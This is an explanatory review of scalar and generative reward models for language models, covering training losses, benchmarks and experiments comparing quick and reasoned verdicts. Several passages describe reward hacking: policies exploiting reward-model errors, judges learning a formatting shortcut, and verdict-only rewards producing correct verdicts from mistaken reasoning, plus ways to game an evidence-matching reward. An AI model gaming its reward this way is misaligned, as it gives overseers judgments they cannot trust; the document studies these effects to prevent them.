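# Generative and scalar reward models: accuracy, cost and hybrids that switch between them

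## Two ways for a reward model to score an answer

A reward model is a machine-learning model that judges a language model's answers in place of a human. Developers need one because human judgment is slow and expensive, and training a language model takes far more of it than people can supply. Most reward models are language models adapted to judging. A scalar reward model outputs a number, while a generative reward model outputs text and can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The reasoning often makes the verdict more accurate but always makes it slower, so several research groups have built hybrids that reason only when a case seems to need it.

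Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and best-of-N selection. In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its answers earn higher rewards. Best-of-N selection doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. A scoring error in best-of-N selection affects only one reply, but in RLHF the policy learns from the error and may come to exploit it.

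### From preferences to scores

Human feedback usually comes as comparisons: one prompt, two answers, and a choice between them. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It supposes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of a judge preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

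P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a reward model gives one answer 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a person would choose the first answer about 82% of the time. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made:

Loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

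The loss is about 0.20 if the person chose the first answer and about 1.70 if they chose the second. In the second case, the correction to the two scores is roughly four and a half times as large.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores, as Nathan Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that a reward model can therefore add the same amount to all its scores for a given prompt without changing any predicted preference. This means that a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, and scores for different prompts need not share a scale.

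### Scalar and generative designs

A language model turns text into vectors of numbers called hidden states, and normally uses the last one to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). To make a scalar reward model, developers usually add a small output layer that converts the hidden state at the end of the answer into a single number, the score. This takes one forward pass (one run of the text through the network).

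A generative reward model keeps the ordinary text output. Its prompt holds instructions for judging, the question and usually two candidate answers, and the model then writes. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, describe the output as a stretch of reasoning J, made up of tokens w₁ to wₙ, followed by a verdict token v that names answer A or answer B. With x now standing for the question and both answers, the probability of the whole output is a product over its tokens:

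P(J, v | x) = P(w₁ | x) · P(w₂ | x, w₁) · … · P(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁) · P(v | x, J)

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, so the model has to generate the tokens one at a time. If it writes 300 tokens of reasoning, it produces the verdict at step 301. The last factor also depends on the reasoning the model happened to write, so a second run can produce different reasoning and the opposite verdict.

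Without the reasoning, the product reduces to P(v | x), a single step, so a generative model that emits only a verdict token is about as fast as a scalar one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, train a language model to do this. They call the result "scalar-style", although it has no added output layer and does not score answers individually. Conversely, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, mention reward models that write out reasoning but still finish with a numerical output.

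The form of a reward model's output is separate from whether the model reasons before judging. A quick verdict is a judgment made in one pass, either as a score or as a first verdict token. A reasoned verdict is a judgment that follows written reasoning.

| | Quick verdict | Reasoned verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | A score in one pass | A written critique, then a score |
| Generative | A or B as the first token | Written reasoning, then A or B |

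Papers that compare "scalar" with "generative" reward models often compare the top left cell of this table with the bottom right. The two cells differ in both output format and reasoning, and the models compared usually differ in training data and size too. Measuring the effect of reasoning alone requires running the same model with and without it.

### One answer at a time, or two together

A reward model can also be pointwise, scoring each answer alone, or pairwise, comparing two answers to pick the better one. Either kind can be scalar or generative. Xu and colleagues built a pairwise scalar model that takes the prompt and two answers as one sequence and outputs a single number, p(x, y₁, y₂), which estimates the difference between the two rewards. They trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss, with p replacing the subtraction of one reward from the other. Malik and colleagues tested generative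 models in two settings, giving one answer an absolute rating and picking the best of four answers, and reported whichever setting worked better for each model.

Pointwise judging suits best-of-N selection because sixteen answers need only sixteen scores. Comparing every pair takes 120 judgments. A knockout tournament takes only fifteen, but one wrong judgment can eliminate the best answer. Pairwise judging doesn't require the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it can represent preferences that run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Pointwise scores can't represent these cycles because they always produce a consistent ranking. Xu and colleagues think allowing cycles captures human preferences better, but it also makes the answers harder to rank.

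Pairwise judges also have position bias, meaning that the order of the two answers can sway the verdict. Xu and colleagues counter it in training by including every pair in both orders, with the label flipped. At test time, the usual remedy is to run the judge twice, swapping the answers for the second run. If the verdict changes with the order, the judge has not distinguished between the answers. This check doubles the compute, but a pointwise model doesn't need it because it scores each answer separately.

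### Training on a group of answers

RLHF algorithms usually use the advantage rather than the raw score. The advantage is the difference between an answer's reward and the reward the policy typically gets on that prompt. PPO (proximal policy optimization) estimates this typical reward with a second network, the critic. Two newer algorithms have no critic. Instead, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm estimates the typical reward from their scores.

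*Back to Basics* (2024) applies RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) to language models. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which subtracts the average reward of the whole group and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, RLOO gives advantages of about 1.33, 0, −0.67 and −0.67, and GRPO gives about 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Both methods make the policy more likely to write answers like the first and less likely to write ones like the last two.

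Any constant added to all the rewards for a prompt cancels out, so the offset that Bradley-Terry leaves undetermined has no effect here. Xu and colleagues use the same fact so that they can use pairwise models. They rewrite the RLOO advantage as the average difference between one answer's reward and each of the other answers' rewards, and a pairwise model can estimate those differences directly.

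### The benchmarks

Developers once tested reward models on held-out human preferences, where accuracy levels off between 60 and 70% because the people who made the choices disagree with each other. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first dedicated benchmark. In each comparison, one answer is better for a reason that someone can verify, such as a bug or a false statement in the other answer. Its four core sections hold 2,985 comparisons: 358 of ordinary chat, 456 of harder chat with trick questions, 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning, which here means mathematics and code. Random guessing would score 50%. A fifth section, Prior Sets, draws about 17,000 comparisons from older preference data and counts for half as much as each of the others. Some later papers, including *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), average only the first four sections, so RewardBench figures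 from different papers don't always match. The top model in the original paper, ArmoRM, scores 89.0 with Prior Sets and would score 90.8 without it.

RewardBench has become less useful for comparing reward models. Many of its chat comparisons set a strong model's answer against a weak one's, so a reward model can score well by recognizing the strong model's style. Its mathematics and code comparisons no longer separate good models, the best of which reach 97%. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) suspect contamination, since many developers train on the dataset used for the mathematics section. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), higher RewardBench scores among top models now correlate with worse results after RLHF.

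*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is designed to keep style from revealing which answer is right. Its statistics table lists 1,327 prompts across chat, code, mathematics and safety, including 129 for chat, though the text gives 183 for chat. GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answers, except for the harmful ones in the safety section, which came from an uncensored Llama model. The errors can be very small. In one example, the right answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says entanglement. One reward model scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, and the wrong answer's score rose to 4.66 when it had an extra clause at the end.

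Every answer in RM-Bench comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which the benchmark groups into difficulty levels according to the styles of the two answers.

| Style of the right answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
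|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

"Easy" means that the right answer has the more elaborate style, and "hard" means that the wrong answer does. The levels don't reflect the question's difficulty, because every question appears in all three. A reward model that always picked the more elaborate answer would score 100% on easy comparisons and 0% on hard ones. Random guessing would score 50% at each level. Wu and colleagues find generative models ahead on the hard level and behind on the easy one, and describe these levels as complex cases and simple tasks. But their finding is better evidence about how well models resist the influence of style than about the value of reasoning on difficult problems.

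Liu and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and how well a policy performs after training, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. They call the RM-Bench correlation strong, but 0.55 is moderate, and it comes from only four reward models, with a p-value of 0.07.

JudgeBench is the closest of the three to a test of reasoning. Tan and colleagues took questions with known answers from hard datasets, had GPT-4o answer each several times, and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This produced 350 pairs of one right and one wrong answer: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning puzzles, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so their style gives little indication of which is right. However, this selection method puts the model that wrote the answers at a disadvantage as a judge. Claude 3.5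 Sonnet's accuracy was 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on a second set of 270 pairs that it had written itself. Scores on the two sets are not comparable, and later work such as *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) treats them as separate splits.

On JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues show each pair to a generative judge in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. They put chance at 50%, which is correct for a pointwise scalar model. But a generative judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders on only 25% of pairs, and one that always picked the first answer would score zero. A generative judge that scores 35% may therefore just be inconsistent, a fault that can't lower a pointwise model's score. The benchmark is also small, with 350 pairs. At 65% accuracy, sampling error alone is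 about five points either way on the full set, and a single coding pair changes the coding score by more than two points.

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2, the most direct attempt at a successor, from 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly reused prompts from public tests. In five domains, the reward model must find the one right answer among four, which lowers chance accuracy to 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and tests whether the model scores all the right answers above the wrong ones without strongly favoring any one of them. Leading models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlate at 0.87 with results in best-of-N selection,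 but they predict PPO training results only roughly.

RewardBench 2 has not replaced the older tests. *CAMEL* and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, both from 2026, report results on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench but not RewardBench 2. *Beyond Rubrics*, from June 2026, reports results on both versions of RewardBench but leaves out the Ties domain because the paper's judges pick a single best answer.

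## Training a judge to reason before it decides

A scalar reward model can give a high score to a wrong answer that reads well. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half that time recording it and 90 minutes editing it. What percentage of the time did she spend editing? One answer correctly adds the times up to 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 by 7.5 without converting the minutes to hours, and reports 12% instead of 20%. The steps come in a sensible order and 12% is believable. A scalar model trained to tell right solutions from wrong ones gave this answer 0.84 out of 1.

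A model that checks the solution in writing has to work through the division itself. The 90 is in minutes and the 7.5 is in hours, so the calculation should be 1.5 / 7.5, which is 20%. The generative model wrote out this correction and gave the solution an average score of 0.25 over 32 attempts. If a second answer had said only "1.5 / 7.5 = 20%", the written check would have ranked it above the longer, wrong answer, which a score based on style would favor. The check is not perfectly reliable, since the average would be close to zero if the model had confidently caught the error every time. On a harder problem about the equation of a line, it narrowly rejected a wrong solution, with an average score of 0.44.

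### The case for reasoning in 2024

Zhang and colleagues trained language models to answer the question "Is the answer correct?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. One version answered immediately, and another wrote a step-by-step check first. When the second version chose among several answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%.

That figure combines the benefit of using any model to choose between answers with the added benefit of using one that reasons. The paper's abstract algebra results show the two separately. Gemini solved 37.9% of those problems with a single answer, 50% when a scalar model picked the answer and 53.5% when the reasoning model picked it. Replacing the scalar model with the reasoning one therefore accounts for 3.5 of the 15.6 percentage points gained.

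These tasks all have answers that a program can check. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, applied the idea to preferences between chat answers. They had Llama 3.1 8B write reasoned verdicts on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 61,000 comparisons. Training the model only on its own reasoning that had led to correct verdicts left accuracy on held-out comparisons unchanged at about 67%. Accuracy rose to 73.9% when they also used reasoning that had led to wrong verdicts as examples of what to avoid. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data did about as well. On RewardBench, whose comparisons differ from the training data, the reasoning model scored 81.9%, a generative model trained to give quick verdicts scored 78.9%, and the Bradley-Terry model scored lower than both.

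Later papers cite this result as evidence that reasoning helps a reward model generalize, but the 81.9% comes from a majority vote over 32 reasoned verdicts. Voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench, so a single reasoned verdict would score about 78%, slightly below a quick verdict. Stronger evidence came from a second experiment, in which Mahan and colleagues trained the same designs on mathematics, code and logic, then tested them on RewardBench's reasoning section. The reasoning model scored 87.2%, the quick generative model scored 70.8%, and the Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance. Voting added 4.9 points on RewardBench here, far too little to explain the 16.4-point gap between the two generative models.

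### Why written reasoning might help

Reasoning before a verdict may improve accuracy because writing gives the model more computation. A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so a judge that answers immediately must reach its verdict within them. Each written token adds another pass that can use the results of earlier ones, which makes longer calculations possible. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter judge with output limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, using the same limit in training and testing. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose with the limit. However, a higher limit also changes what the model writes, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of more computation.

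More reasoning doesn't always make a judge more accurate. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a model known for long reasoning, on 300 RewardBench comparisons. It did worse than a smaller model they had trained specifically to judge. The idea that extra computation alone improves judgments is still a conjecture.

Another proposal is that reasoning draws on skills the model learned in pretraining, such as explaining, calculating and spotting mistakes. Zhang and colleagues argue that a scalar model leaves its ability to generate text unused. But their generative model without written checks only matched the scalar model or slightly beat it. They also found that training a model to solve problems as well as check solutions made it better at checking, although too many solutions in the training mix made it worse. This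 shows that skill at solving problems carries over to judging, but the experiments didn't vary the pretraining, so they can't show where that skill came from.

Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether solving a problem before grading it helps a judge. Their judge, RM-R1, first classifies each prompt as chat or reasoning. For reasoning prompts, it solves the problem and compares both answers with its own solution. Compared with having the judge write grading criteria for every prompt, this procedure raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning section from 94.2% to 96.3%, removing about a third of the errors. The new instructions added the classification and the solving together, so some of the gain could come from the classification. The approach also depends on the judge's ability, since a judge that gets the problem wrong may reject a correct answer.

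Reasoning also lets the judge choose criteria to suit the prompt. For example, accuracy matters most when answering a medical question, but not when writing a short poem. Liu and colleagues call these criteria principles and tested their effect on untrained models. When GPT-4o used its own principles, its accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat section barely changed, from 76.1% without any to 75.9%. Principles that had already led to correct verdicts raised it to 77.8%, but selecting them required the right answers, which a judge doesn't have in actual use.

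Writing criteria has a clearer benefit after training, though the benefit is modest. DeepSeek-GRM, the judge that Liu and colleagues built, averaged 69.9% across several benchmarks with principles and 67.5% without them. In RM-R1, adding criteria to the prompt raised the RewardBench average from 89.5% to 90.1%. These experiments isolate the effect of writing criteria.

Averaging several judgments is the easiest explanation to test, because the model stays the same and only the number of samples changes. If a judge writes K separate pieces of reasoning J₁ to J_K about an answer y to a prompt x, the averaged score is

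Score(x, y) = (1/K) · [P(Yes | x, y, J₁) + … + P(Yes | x, y, J_K)]

Combining several judgments from a generative model tends to cancel out mistakes that appear in only some of them, but not mistakes that the model makes every time. A scalar model gains nothing from repetition because it gives the same score on every run.

The gain from voting depends on the baseline. DeepSeek-GRM's average rises from 67.9% with one random sample to 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. But it scores 69.9% on a single run if it always chooses the most probable next token, and 32 samples beat that by only 1.1 points. Liu and colleagues got more from voting by training a scalar model to score each written judgment and counting only the higher-scoring half, which raised the average to 72.8%. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) report that 16 votes improved their 8-billion-parameter judge by 0.4 points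 on RM-Bench and 0.6 on JudgeBench.

Liu and colleagues also tested a model that writes a critique and then outputs a scalar score. Voting over eight samples raised its average by only 0.3 points. The critiques differed a lot between samples but the scores varied little, which suggests that the scores depended little on the content of the critiques.

Chen and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same comparisons with and without reasoning to measure its overall effect. The version trained only to output verdicts averaged 77.4% on three benchmarks, while RM-R1, which reasons first, averaged 81.2%. RM-R1 had also learned from reasoning written by stronger models, which could account for some of the difference. But a third version that learned from the same reasoning and then trained on verdicts alone reached only 77.8%, so learning from that reasoning accounts for little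 of the gain by itself. The training methods still differed, because only RM-R1 used reinforcement learning.

### How the training works

Training starts with labeled comparisons. RM-R1 uses about 72,000, covering chat, safety, mathematics and code. Their quality matters because a judge can learn any pattern that predicts the label. In one large public dataset, Chen and colleagues found a group of comparisons in which the rejected answers consistently contained a formatting marker and the preferred answers did not. A judge could have learned to look for the marker and ignore the content of the answers. Chen and colleagues removed the whole group, about 30% of the dataset.

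Many developers then train the judge to imitate written reasoning. For RM-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote judgments on about 8,700 comparisons. Roughly a quarter were wrong, so Chen and colleagues gave those to OpenAI's o3 with the correct verdicts and had it write corrected versions. The judge then learned to reproduce these texts token by token, as in ordinary language-model training.

The imitation stage is optional. Without it, reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek-GRM's score by 2.6 points to 68.7%, compared with 69.9% for the full procedure. In RM-R1, imitation raised the RewardBench average from 90.8% to 91.4%, although the score on the reasoning section fell from 96.3% to 95.2%. Imitation also made RM-R1's reinforcement learning more stable. Without it, a 14-billion-parameter version gradually learned to write longer judgments, but its reward dropped sharply near the end of training.

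Explanations written by a model that already knows the verdict can be poor training data for a judge. Mahan and colleagues found that a judge trained on them matched their best model on familiar data but scored below the untrained model on RewardBench. Liu and colleagues noticed that a model shown the right answer sometimes skipped steps in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. Yet Wang and colleagues trained a strong judge entirely on such explanations. A separate model saw each verdict and wrote several justifications for it, and a filter kept those most specific to the comparison. They used a million labeled comparisons and 1.5 million unlabeled ones, in total about forty times as many as UltraFeedback contains, so scale and filtering may make up for the weakness of these explanations.

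The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the judge is trained the way the policy is in RLHF. The judge writes several judgments of the same comparison, and each is rewarded according to whether its final verdict matches the label. RM-R1 uses GRPO, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

Suppose the judge writes seven judgments, the number RM-R1 uses, and five of them reach the correct verdict. The average reward is 3/7, or about 0.43, and the standard deviation is about 0.90. Each correct judgment then has an advantage of about 0.63 and each wrong one about −1.58. The update makes the text of the correct judgments more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all seven were correct, or all seven wrong, every advantage would be zero and the comparison would not change the judge, so computation is wasted on comparisons that are very easy or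 that the judge always gets wrong.

GRPO gives every token in a judgment the same advantage. A careful argument and a lucky guess receive the same reward if they end in the same verdict, and a random guess between two answers is right half the time.

### Choices that differ between systems

RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM both reward only a correct result in training, but their judges produce different outputs. RM-R1's judge picks the better of two answers. DeepSeek-GRM's reads all the answers together and gives each a score from 1 to 10, receiving a reward of +1 if the best answer gets the highest score and −1 otherwise. This scoring also works with a single answer or with more than two. When DeepSeek-GRM judges the same answers several times, it adds up the scores. Eight rounds of judging give each answer a total between 8 and 80, which makes ties less likely than on a ten-point scale.

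The two systems also get the examples they learn to imitate from different sources. Liu and colleagues sampled judgments from language models they had not yet trained to judge, and discarded the judgments that picked the wrong answer. They also dropped any comparison for which every sampled judgment was correct.

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that also depends on the reasoning. It builds on the observation that a preference between two answers often depends on a few specific differences, so its judge lists those differences before it chooses any criteria.

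| System | What the judge writes before its verdict | Source of the reasoning it imitates | Reward in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | For reasoning prompts, its own solution; for chat, weighted criteria; then an evaluation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with corrections by o3 | +1 for a correct verdict, −1 for a wrong one |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Principles and a critique, with a score for each answer | Filtered samples from language models not yet trained to judge | +1 if the best answer scores highest, −1 otherwise |
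| RightDiff | Differences, criteria based on them, and a result for each criterion | A 397-billion-parameter Qwen model | Zero for a wrong verdict; otherwise, the degree of match with reference evidence |

RM-R1's best version has 32 billion parameters and averages 81.5% on the benchmarks RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. The best scalar model in the same comparison has 70 billion parameters and averages 78.8%. DeepSeek-GRM, with 27 billion parameters, passed GPT-4o's 71.3% only with the filter on its votes, averaging 72.0% with eight samples and 72.8% with 32.

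Few prompts come with a trustworthy preference label, so *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns ordinary prompts into comparisons whose better answer is known. The prompts include both questions with checkable answers and open-ended requests. Reinforcement learning can then reward correct verdicts on either kind, and the rewards also discourage biased judging. The resulting judges learned to outline criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck whether each answer was correct. Whitehouse and colleagues report that J1 beat OpenAI's o1-mini and, on some benchmarks, the larger DeepSeek-R1.

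The branch-and-rethink model of Jiao and colleagues (October 2025) judges answers in two turns. In the first turn, it picks out the few issues that matter most in the comparison, and in the second it rereads the answers, focusing on those issues.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Rewarding only the verdict gives the judge no direct incentive to reason well. In one example from RM-R1, the judge compares two lists of sickle-cell symptoms, and its choice matches the label. One of its reasons is that the other list includes vision loss, which it calls atypical of the disease. But vision loss is a recognized complication of sickle-cell disease, which can damage the retina. The verdict would still earn the full reward, and reinforcement learning would make the mistaken claim more likely along with the rest of the text.

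RightDiff is an attempt to prevent this. For each difference between two answers, its judge quotes supporting passages from both and marks the difference as material or immaterial. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. The judge then turns the material differences into criteria, applies each criterion to both answers and gives its verdict.

To produce the training examples, a larger model did these steps one at a time. When it wrote the criteria, it could see the prompt and the list of differences but not the answers, which made it harder to invent criteria that justified an existing preference. Chen and colleagues kept only examples with the right verdict and accurate quotations. They used 50,000 comparisons for imitation and 5,000 for reinforcement learning. The 5,000 were comparisons that the judge got right in two to six of eight attempts, chosen so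 that most groups of attempts would contain both right and wrong verdicts.

The material differences and criteria from the larger model's examples serve as reference evidence. During reinforcement learning, another language model compares the judge's claims with this evidence and gives each match a value s between 0 and 1. With K items of reference evidence, the reward is

Reward = V · (s₁ + s₂ + … ) / K, where V is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one

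Suppose there are four reference items of evidence and the judge matches two fully and one by half. The reward is 2.5/4, or about 0.63, if the verdict is correct and zero if it is wrong. Two limits make the reward harder to exploit. Each claim can match only one item, so a vague remark can't be credited several times. Claims beyond the number of reference items don't count, so a long list of guesses doesn't raise the reward. Without this second limit, the judge listed an average of 8.1 differences per comparison instead of 3.3.

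Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge with this reward and with a reward for the verdict alone. They measured spurious correctness, meaning correct verdicts that the reference evidence does not support.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Then reward for the verdict alone | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
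| Then reward for the verdict and evidence | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

Rewarding only the verdict almost doubled spurious correctness. On comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, the rate also rose, from 10.8% to 22.5%. Accuracy increased slightly, from 74.5% to 75.1%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

The measure has weaknesses. Language models both wrote the reference evidence and decided what matched it, so a judge would count as spuriously correct if its reason was valid but missing from the reference. RightDiff also trains the judge to match this kind of evidence, so its low rate of 5.1% partly reflects how well the judge learned that target. The RM-Bench results support the same conclusion without relying on the reference evidence. On that benchmark, where style can mislead a judge, rewarding only the verdict lowered accuracy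 by 1.7 points, though it raised accuracy on RewardBench.

The experiments cover two small models from one family, so they don't establish that every judge trained on verdicts will drift this way. RM-R1 was also trained on verdicts alone and did well on RM-Bench. Matching the evidence also doesn't prove that the verdict depends on it, since a model could learn to list the expected differences and still decide by some other cue. A direct test would be to change the written differences and see whether the verdict changes.

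Chen and colleagues also state that RightDiff surpasses all open-source reward models. Its average of 81.1% on RewardBench and RM-Bench is the highest in their comparison, but they left out several stronger models, including the larger versions of RM-R1. According to figures in the RM-R1 paper, the 14-billion-parameter version averages 85.2% on the same two benchmarks, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model about the size of RightDiff, averages 81.3%.

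## Where reasoning improves accuracy and where it does not

Two systems from 2026 can give either a quick or a reasoned verdict, so their scores can be used to compare the two kinds of verdict within the same model. Wu and colleagues trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of F/S-RM (Fast-Slow Thinking Reward Model), and Zhu and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter CAMEL. All three models are built on Alibaba's Qwen3 language models.

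| Model | Verdict | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F/S-RM 4B | Quick | 85.9% | 77.7% | 67.0% | 76.9% |
| F/S-RM 4B | Reasoned | 90.5% | 84.6% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| F/S-RM 8B | Quick | 87.5% | 80.3% | 65.1% | 77.6% |
| F/S-RM 8B | Reasoned | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% | 84.2% |
| CAMEL 14B | Quick | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 76.8% |
| CAMEL 14B | Reasoned | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% | 82.9% |

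Reasoning raised every score, by 2.3 to 9.4 points. However, the JudgeBench scores of F/S-RM and CAMEL are not comparable. Wu and colleagues apparently scored each order of a pair separately, because their counts add up to 700 judgments, twice the 350 pairs that GPT-4o wrote. Zhu and colleagues' error rates imply about 620 comparisons, which matches the number of pairs from GPT-4o and Claude combined.

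### How much of the gain comes from reasoning

CAMEL's gains depend partly on how Zhu and colleagues trained it. Their reinforcement learning rewarded only the verdict that follows the reasoning, which left the quick verdict with less training. They also trained the same base model to output only a verdict, then tested it with and without reasoning at each stage. Each cell gives the figure for quick verdicts first, then the figure for reasoned ones.

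| Training of the 14-billion-parameter base model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% → 83.3% | 71.1% → 73.2% | 62.6% → 65.0% |
| Supervised training on verdicts | 90.6% → 90.5% | 72.7% → 72.7% | 64.8% → 66.1% |
| Then reinforcement learning on verdicts | 91.2% → 90.0% | 83.5% → 84.0% | 62.9% → 74.2% |

With reinforcement learning, the quick verdict scored 83.5% on RM-Bench, almost as high as CAMEL's 84.2% with reasoning. Most of CAMEL's 9.4-point gain there therefore seems to come from reinforcement learning, which its own quick verdict did not receive directly. On JudgeBench, by contrast, the best-trained quick verdict scored only 62.9%, and reasoning added 11.3 points. Reasoning lowered the RewardBench score of both trained models in Zhu and colleagues' results, although they conclude that it helps consistently on all benchmarks.

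The measured gain from reasoning also depends on how researchers obtain the quick answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) studied models answering questions rather than judging answers. When told to show no working, 29 open-weight models still answered at length a third of the time. The most accurate model tested gained 2.7 points from reasoning when the researchers only asked for a direct answer, and 16.0 points when they forced one by starting the answer and cutting it short. F/S-RM and CAMEL take the quick verdict from the first token, so no reasoning can come before it. An experiment that only asks a judge to be brief could report a much smaller gain from reasoning.

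The evidence on how model size affects the gain from reasoning is mixed. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares Qwen3 judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on RewardBench with their reasoning mode on and off. Judges that reasoned were generally more accurate, even when those that didn't had worked examples, grading criteria, reference answers or several votes. They were also about 6% more consistent under biases such as a change in the order of the answers. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which studies judges for tasks involving images, found clear gains at 8 billion parameters but little gain in larger models, where reasoning sometimes seemed to amplify biases. But Chen and colleagues found that larger versions of RM-R1 gained more from training to reason, and F/S-RM's average gain is 6.6 points at 8 billion parameters and 4.6 at 4 billion. The studies differ in tasks and training,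 so a developer can't predict the gain from size alone.

### Large gains in mathematics and code

Wu and colleagues also give F/S-RM's scores for each section of the benchmarks.

| Section | 8B, quick | 8B, reasoned | Gain, 8B | Gain, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: chat | 88.1% | 94.4% | +6.3 | +3.0 |
| RewardBench: harder chat | 84.2% | 85.0% | +0.8 | +2.1 |
| RewardBench: safety | 86.3% | 89.5% | +3.2 | +2.5 |
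| RewardBench: mathematics and code | 89.1% | 94.8% | +5.7 | +7.0 |
| RM-Bench: chat | 82.7% | 83.9% | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| RM-Bench: safety | 93.1% | 94.5% | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| RM-Bench: mathematics | 75.7% | 89.4% | +13.7 | +14.1 |
| RM-Bench: code | 64.9% | 75.8% | +10.9 | +4.1 |
| JudgeBench: knowledge | 62.6% | 61.9% | −0.7 | −5.6 |
| JudgeBench: reasoning puzzles | 58.6% | 77.6% | +19.0 | +10.2 |
| JudgeBench: mathematics | 78.4% | 82.1% | +3.7 | +6.7 |
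| JudgeBench: coding | 67.9% | 81.0% | +13.1 | +4.7 |

Reasoning improves accuracy most in mathematics, code and puzzles. Familiarity with these subjects from training probably does not explain this, because about 73% of F/S-RM's 20,000 training comparisons were chat.

Reasoning can add little accuracy where the quick verdict is already usually right, so the share of errors it removes is also informative. On RM-Bench, reasoning removed 56% of the 8-billion-parameter model's errors in mathematics, 31% in code, 20% in safety and only 7% in chat. The accuracy gain in safety was small partly because the quick verdict was already right 93% of the time. Chat had more room for improvement, since the quick verdict was wrong on more than one comparison in six.

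One of CAMEL's mathematics comparisons shows what reasoning can fix. The problem asks for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. For a point on the curve, the squared distance is

x² + (x²/2 − 9)² = x⁴/4 − 8x² + 81

This is smallest when x² = 16, which gives 17. The wrong answer began with the correct formula but incorrectly expanded it to 5x⁴/4 − 9x² + 81, then used calculus and ended up with 81. It looked competent, and CAMEL chose it in its quick verdict, but the model changed its verdict after working through the expansion in writing.

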